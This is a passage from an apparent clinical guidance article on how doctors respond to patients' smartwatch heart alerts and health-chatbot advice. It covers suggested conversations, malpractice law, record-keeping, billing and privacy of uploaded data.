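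The evidence that chatbots erode trust comes mainly from the experiments on disagreement and from reports of patients challenging their doctors. In the Polish survey, half of the people who used AI for health said they had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendation afterwards. Patients can question a doctor without distrusting them, and doing so may catch mistakes. Ding and Wang (2026), however, combined several methods and suggest that using AI for self-diagnosis may be associated with more participation in care and more trust in physicians.

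Chatbots also affect whether and when people see a clinician. In the Polish survey, 52% of those who used AI before a visit said they had booked one sooner because of it, and 28% had at some point decided against a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one.

The two views can both be true. Poor access and the wish for a quick answer explain fairly well why people start using a chatbot, while the erosion view is about what happens after the chatbot contradicts the doctor. Researchers could distinguish them by measuring the same people's trust before and after they start using chatbots, or by testing whether chatbot use falls when a clinic offers faster replies. A clinic that answers messages promptly addresses a problem that exists on either view.

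### When the alert was false

No trial has tested the wordings below. They draw on the experiments above and on ordinary good practice, and clinicians should adapt them to how they speak.

Before calling an alert false, the doctor needs evidence from the time it occurred. If the watch recorded a tracing that clearly shows another rhythm, the doctor can say:

"The watch correctly detected that your pulse was uneven. The tracing shows extra beats, not atrial fibrillation. Extra beats are common, and yours don't need treatment. If you get another alert, record an ECG and send it to us. If you faint or have chest pain, call an ambulance, even if the watch shows a normal rhythm."

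The instructions for the next alert may matter as much as the reassurance, given the loss of confidence among the stroke survivors. If there is no tracing and later tests are normal, the doctor can't honestly promise that the watch was wrong:

"We haven't found atrial fibrillation. It can come and go, so I can't rule it out completely, but in a healthy person your age a false alarm is more likely."

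A patient at low risk who keeps getting distressing false alerts may reasonably decide with the doctor to switch the notifications off. Doing so is riskier for someone who has had a stroke.

### When the chatbot was wrong

If the chatbot was too reassuring and the patient is in danger, the doctor should start with what to do. The doctor could tell the wheezing man, "You need emergency treatment now. Your inhaler hasn't worked after four doses, so it isn't safe to wait." They can discuss the chatbot after he is breathing comfortably.

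If the chatbot was too alarming, there is time for a fuller explanation. Suppose a patient with headaches has read that they could mean a brain tumor:

"I can see why the chatbot's answer included a tumor, because tumors can cause headaches. But the answer didn't take into account that yours started the week you gave up coffee, and a chatbot can't examine you. I think a tumor is very unlikely, so I don't recommend a scan now. If the headaches keep getting worse or start waking you at night, I'd change my mind. Let's speak again in two weeks."

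This names the fact the chatbot lacked, which is more useful than saying that chatbots make mistakes. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers in the Penn State experiment, similarly recommends explaining why an AI's answer might differ from the doctor's, for example because its data came mostly from a different population. His colleague Cheng Chen suggests a subtler approach, such as saying that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. That may work when only the doctor has seen the AI's answer, but a patient who brings in the chat already knows that the two differ.

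An explanation also has to make sense to the patient. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment with 1,502 US adults. Participants trusted a human nurse more than an AI, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered most. "You don't need a scan" may sound careless to someone who believes that more testing is always safer. The doctor can ask whether the patient usually prefers to have every test or to wait and see. The answer helps the doctor choose what to explain, but it doesn't change the probability of a tumor.

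### When the chatbot was right and the doctor was wrong

Suppose a doctor diagnosed a chest infection and discounted a chat that mentioned pulmonary embolism, and a scan two days later shows a clot. The patient needs treatment first, and then a plain admission:

"I told you this was a chest infection, and I was wrong. You have a clot in your lung. I should have asked about your leg when you showed me that chat, and I'm sorry. We're starting treatment now, and I'll come back this afternoon to go through what happened."

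The experiments on AI doctors and robots favor taking responsibility and giving a specific explanation, but the main reason to do both is that the patient is entitled to the truth. Chatbots also mention clots to many people who don't have one, which matters for how far the patient should trust the next answer, but saying so immediately would be a mistake because it would sound like an excuse. At a later visit, the doctor can say, "The chatbot was right to mention a clot, and I want you to keep showing me things like that. Some of its warnings will turn out to be nothing, so let's check them together."

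The doctor shouldn't overcorrect either. A doctor who has missed a clot has reason to find out which question they didn't ask, and perhaps to ask it routinely, but one miss doesn't make every later chatbot suggestion more likely to be right.

### When nobody knows yet

Ramaswamy describes a man with a bladder mass that looked like cancer. While they wait for the biopsy result, such patients can ask a chatbot about the mass as often as they like and get the same list of possibilities, from inflammation to cancer. He calls this "a three-day anxiety fest" and says it is best to tell the patient not to think about it. Few people could follow that advice. A definite time for the next news may be easier to hold on to:

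"I don't know yet whether this is cancer, and you can't find out from a chatbot either, because the answer depends on the biopsy. The result should arrive on Thursday, and I'll call you that afternoon even if it hasn't. If you can't pass urine or you start passing clots, go to the emergency department and don't wait for my call. If you read something that frightens you before then, write it down and we'll go through it."

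The doctor then has to call the patient on Thursday, because someone who hears nothing will probably go back to the chatbot for an answer.

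## Recording the decision and who is answerable

A clinician who looks at a patient's reading or chatbot conversation has to respond sensibly to it. Declining to look doesn't remove that responsibility, because the patient has still reported that something may be wrong. Xie and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States, argue that clinicians may increase their legal risk by ignoring a chatbot's warning about a clear danger or by relying on its advice without checking it.

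One way to divide responsibility is by who controls what. Developers would answer for how the chatbot works, and clinicians for responding reasonably to advice they have seen that could affect care. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient with chronic kidney disease to take ibuprofen regularly, which can damage the kidneys further. The doctor isn't to blame for that advice but, having seen it, should check the patient's kidney function and medications, explain the danger and offer a safer painkiller.

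Australian advice is similar. Writing for Avant, an organization that defends and insures doctors, Baird warns in *When AI enters your practice* (2026) that doctors carry the legal risk whether they act on an AI recommendation or decide not to.

Looking at one tracing doesn't commit a doctor to monitoring the patient's heart from then on. But a doctor who asks a patient to send readings has made those readings part of the patient's care, and a court would probably expect someone to read them. Responsibility is less clear for readings nobody asked for. *Utilizing data from wearable devices*, from the patient safety organization ECRI, lists as an open question whether physicians are liable for data from a device they neither prescribed nor recommended.

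A doctor can reasonably decline to go through six months of sleep charts after asking what worries the patient and finding no symptom or alert. Refusing to look at a tracing labeled as AF is much harder to justify, because it takes a minute to read and could change treatment.

### What a patient has to prove

The details of negligence law vary by country and state, but a patient who sues a doctor generally has to prove four things:

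1. The doctor owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The doctor breached that duty by giving care below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field.
3. The breach caused the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind the law compensates.

The patient has to show that each of these is more likely than not. Courts often judge the second by what competent doctors usually do. Few doctors have a routine for wearables, so usual practice is little help there and guidelines may carry more weight.

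No court appears to have ruled on a malpractice claim over an ignored watch alert, a drug started because of such an alert, or a chatbot conversation that a patient showed a doctor. ASHRM's *Getting risk ready for the wearable revolution* (2024), written for hospital risk managers, reported no known US claims involving wearables. The Florida lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the chatbot's advice, not a doctor's response to it. The two invented cases below therefore rely on general principles, and a court could see them differently.

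### An ignored alert followed by a stroke

Suppose a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure shows his doctor an AF label on his watch. The doctor says watches are unreliable and does nothing, and four months later the man has a stroke caused by AF. The doctor clearly owed him a duty of care. A court would probably find a breach too, since American and European guidelines accept a wearable's tracing for diagnosis once a physician has reviewed it. It would be harder to determine whether reading the tracing would have prevented the stroke.

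The nearest decided case is *Gillian Dakin v South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), a judgment of the County Court at Middlesbrough in England, though it did not involve a wearable. A nurse saw a hospital physician about palpitations in January 2016 and had a stroke caused by AF that July. The trust admitted that the physician should have ordered a 24-hour ECG, and accepted that anticoagulants would probably have prevented the stroke if doctors had diagnosed AF in time. The trial was about whether monitoring would have found the AF.

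The judge decided that the 24-hour ECG would probably have missed the AF, because the episodes weren't happening daily. But her symptoms continued, so doctors would then have ordered a seven-day recorder that she could switch on when she felt them. He also found that by then she was having episodes several times a week. A doctor who omits a test therefore can't rely on arguing that it would have been normal, because a court may also consider the tests that should have followed.

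The missing ECG also affected how the judge weighed the evidence, because the trust's failure had deprived the patient of a recording that might have proved her case. The judge followed an earlier Court of Appeal decision, under which courts should "judge a claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically". The patient still had to prove her case, and a county court judgment doesn't bind other courts. But if a doctor ignores an alert and orders no test, another court could weigh the evidence in the same way.

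The man with the watch would have a stronger case than the nurse in one respect, since his phone may hold a dated tracing that shows AF. He would still have to prove that treatment would have prevented the stroke. That was the only issue left by the end of the High Court trial in *Phoebe Charmaine Pickering v Cambridge University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2022), which concerned a delay in giving heparin, a fast-acting anticoagulant. Some US states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, even if the harm would probably have happened anyway.

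### A drug started on an unconfirmed alert

Suppose a doctor prescribes an anticoagulant to a 68-year-old woman after a single irregular-pulse notification, without an ECG, and she has a brain bleed. She would have a strong argument that the doctor breached the duty of care, because a pulse notification alone isn't a diagnosis. ECRI also advises providers to confirm data from commercial wearables with a clinical assessment before starting or changing care.

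Whether the breach caused the bleed depends on what an ECG or longer monitoring would have shown. If she had only extra beats, she had no reason to take the drug, and her claim is strong provided the drug caused the bleed. If she had AF, a careful doctor would probably have prescribed the same drug a few days later, so she might have had the bleed anyway. Later tests may not settle this, since AF comes and goes. The doctor's failure to get a tracing would then have caused the uncertainty, and an English court might again give her the benefit of some doubt. She might have a separate claim if the doctor never explained the risk of bleeding or how uncertain the diagnosis was.

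Patients have brought comparable claims over other software. *When you wear AI on your sleeve*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizes a study that found only 51 cases of injury involving software. It describes patients who argued that their doctor should have ignored a wrong recommendation or reached the right decision independently. In one such case, doctors had followed cardiac screening software. A cardiologist who prescribes after reading a clear AF tracing is in a much better position, because the decision rests on the cardiologist's own reading rather than the watch's label.

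### A model note

A useful note records how the clinician reached the decision, so that a colleague can continue the work and a court can see what the clinician knew at the time. This example is for a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure whose tracing is too poor to read.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and feature | Patient's own Apple Watch, ECG app (cleared feature); recorded June 8, 9:40 p.m., at rest, no symptoms |
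| What it showed | Software label "atrial fibrillation"; I read the tracing, but the signal is too poor to confirm AF |
| My estimate | AF about 5% before I saw the watch; about even afterwards |
| Confirming test, or reason for none | 12-lead ECG today shows normal rhythm; 14-day monitor ordered, result due June 26; J. Lee to chase |
| Decision | No anticoagulant unless a tracing confirms AF; patient agrees |
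| Safety-net advice | Ambulance for facial droop, weak arm, slurred speech, chest pain or fainting, whatever the watch shows; phone us if no result by June 28 |

If the clinician orders no test, the fourth line gives the reason, such as "No test: one low oxygen reading on a cold night; 97% on the clinic oximeter after warming the hand." For a chat, the first two lines give the chatbot's name, the date, what the patient typed and what the chatbot advised. No study appears to have tested this format. Using it for every readiness score would be excessive, and Xie and colleagues suggest that low-risk advice, such as a tip about sleep, needs no structured note.

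*When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room*, 2026 guidance from the US malpractice insurer Copic, recommends recording that the clinician discussed the AI information, acknowledged the patient's concern and explained why they accepted or declined the AI's suggestions. It prefers "patient inquired about" to "patient insists" or "patient demands". Copic also says many claims arise because the doctor never explained why it was too early for a test, rather than because the doctor refused it. A note such as "no scan now; reconsider if headaches persist for two weeks" records that explanation. Copic cites commentary for much of its advice and gives no claims figures.

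*Is AI A OK*, an Australian article for general practitioners, says that courts often prefer the doctor's account of a disputed consultation if the record supports it. In the Dakin case, the trust argued that the medical records, which repeatedly mentioned anxiety, were more reliable than the family's memories. But the judge weighed both and found that anxiety had become the explanation "largely by default" because nobody had properly investigated atrial fibrillation. The patient had come to believe it herself and tried to calm down during episodes, which made anxiety look more plausible to her doctors. Writing "false alarm" before anyone has checked the rhythm could mislead later doctors in the same way.

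Clinicians should record the estimate on the day they make it, because nobody can reconstruct it fairly after a stroke. If they add something later, they should date it, label it as a late entry, and leave the original unchanged.

### When to keep the tracing or chat

The clinic should store a tracing if it contributed to a diagnosis, changed treatment, or led a clinician to overrule the watch's label. It should also store a chat that affected a decision or contained a warning the clinician rejected. Other material usually needs only a line in the note.

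A whole chat may run to many pages and include private details about the patient's relatives, so the clinic can store just the relevant question and answer, with the date, and record which parts the clinician read. Xie and colleagues suggest screenshots that show the time and the period the data cover, such as the past 30 days. For ECGs, the original file is better than a screenshot.

If everything is filed, a later reader may assume that someone reviewed it all. According to Baird, it also isn't yet settled whether a doctor is responsible for everything a patient tells an AI tool that asks questions before a visit, or only for the summary the tool produces. He advises doctors to treat the summary as a starting point and to correct any errors in their own record.

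A reading left out of the record may still exist as a dated copy on the patient's phone. ASHRM describes a 2014 Canadian injury case in which a personal trainer used Fitbit data to show reduced activity after a traffic accident. It expects both sides in US malpractice cases to use wearable data.

### Readings sent between visits

Patients need to know who reads their messages and when, before they send the first one. A clinic that reads them only on weekdays could give every patient this notice:

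"Our nurses read tracings and messages from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and reply within one working day. Nobody here watches your device, and nobody reads messages at night or on weekends. If you faint, have chest pain or have signs of a stroke, call an ambulance, even if you have already written to us. If you haven't heard from us after one working day, phone the clinic."

The clinic's notice should also state which readings it wants and how often. Cassavar (2025), a cardiologist and medical director at the US malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, has staff sort and prioritize messages. He says it's time to talk with a patient who sends eight rhythm strips a day. *Wearable technology*, guidance from another insurer, Coverys, warns that an unprepared organization may face claims for failure to monitor. When a clinician prescribes monitoring, it advises recording a discussion of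 the risks and of who is responsible for what. It also advises telling patients to seek emergency care if they feel ill, even while the team is monitoring them. A notice helps only if the clinic follows it, and it wouldn't excuse ignoring a dangerous tracing that a nurse had already opened.

A delay in following up on heart monitor findings can be dangerous. The American College of Cardiology's *Failure to Address Cardiac Event Monitor Findings Increases Risk of Death* (2026) describes a malpractice claim involving a patient who was sent home with a prescribed monitor after heart block developed during surgery. The monitor recorded more heart block and bursts of a dangerous fast rhythm, but the cardiologist didn't review the findings for six weeks. Staff then left a voicemail saying there were no new changes. The patient had already walked out of one appointment because of the long wait,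 and the next available one was three months away. The patient had a heart attack and died before that appointment.

The patient also had severe narrowing of the heart's arteries, so a faster review might not have prevented the death. Because a doctor had ordered the monitor, it was clearer who was responsible for reading the recording than it would be with a watch. With either device, staff shouldn't reassure a patient before a clinician has read the recording, and someone should check whether a patient who misses an appointment has a result waiting.

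### Who pays for the time

US remote-monitoring codes generally pay for medical devices a clinician has ordered, so they don't cover reviewing data from a watch the patient bought. KevinMD's *How to use patient wearable data in cardiology visits* (2026), a clinician's opinion article, says no billing code exists for reviewing data from patients' own wearables. Henry reports that the AMA wants policymakers to create or clarify a way to bill for this review during a visit. Doctors who bill by time may be able to count the minutes they spend reading a tracing on the day of a visit, but they often earn nothing for reading one on another day.

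If a clinic receives 15 readings a day and each takes four minutes to open, assess, answer and record, that is an hour of unpaid work. Telling patients that watches are unreliable takes a few seconds, and the clinic may never hear about the few who turn out to be ill. A conscientious doctor can therefore start dismissing readings without deciding that they are worthless. Where clinics are paid for tests but not for reviewing readings, the same pressure can lead a doctor to order a heart monitor without looking closely at the tracing. Paying a fee for every reading could instead encourage clinics to collect data that nobody needs.

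Germany pays for approved health apps, which gives them a way into ordinary care, but the money goes mainly to the app's maker and doesn't pay a doctor to read an alert from any watch a patient owns. The AMA's survey also suggests that payment alone isn't enough. France has defined payment routes, yet its doctors were the least likely to have built wearable data into their work. The AMA attributes this partly to their worries about liability, which were the highest of the six countries.

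### Privacy of uploaded records

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but generally not consumer apps. Benton reports that it doesn't cover ChatGPT Health. An opinion article in Undark (2026) says the same of most wearable data, and warns that if companies sell this data to brokers, an employer, insurer or police force could use it to infer sensitive facts. Other laws may apply, particularly in the European Union, where the general data protection law covers health data held by technology companies. When a US clinic copies a tracing into its records, HIPAA protects that copy but not the one on the watch company's servers.

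Clinicians should explain this before they suggest that a patient upload records to a chatbot. They rarely need to suggest it, since the patient can show an existing chat on their phone. The Maryland Health Care Commission advises clinicians to encourage patients to read an app's privacy policy and check whether the company can sell or share their data without consent and whether they can delete the data. Staff should follow Baird's advice never to enter identifiable patient information into AI tools that aren't approved for health care, even to draft a letter.

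A doctor could tell the patient, "The privacy law that covers your records here may not cover that app. You don't need to upload anything for me to help you. If you do upload anything, first check whether the company can share your records and whether you can delete them."
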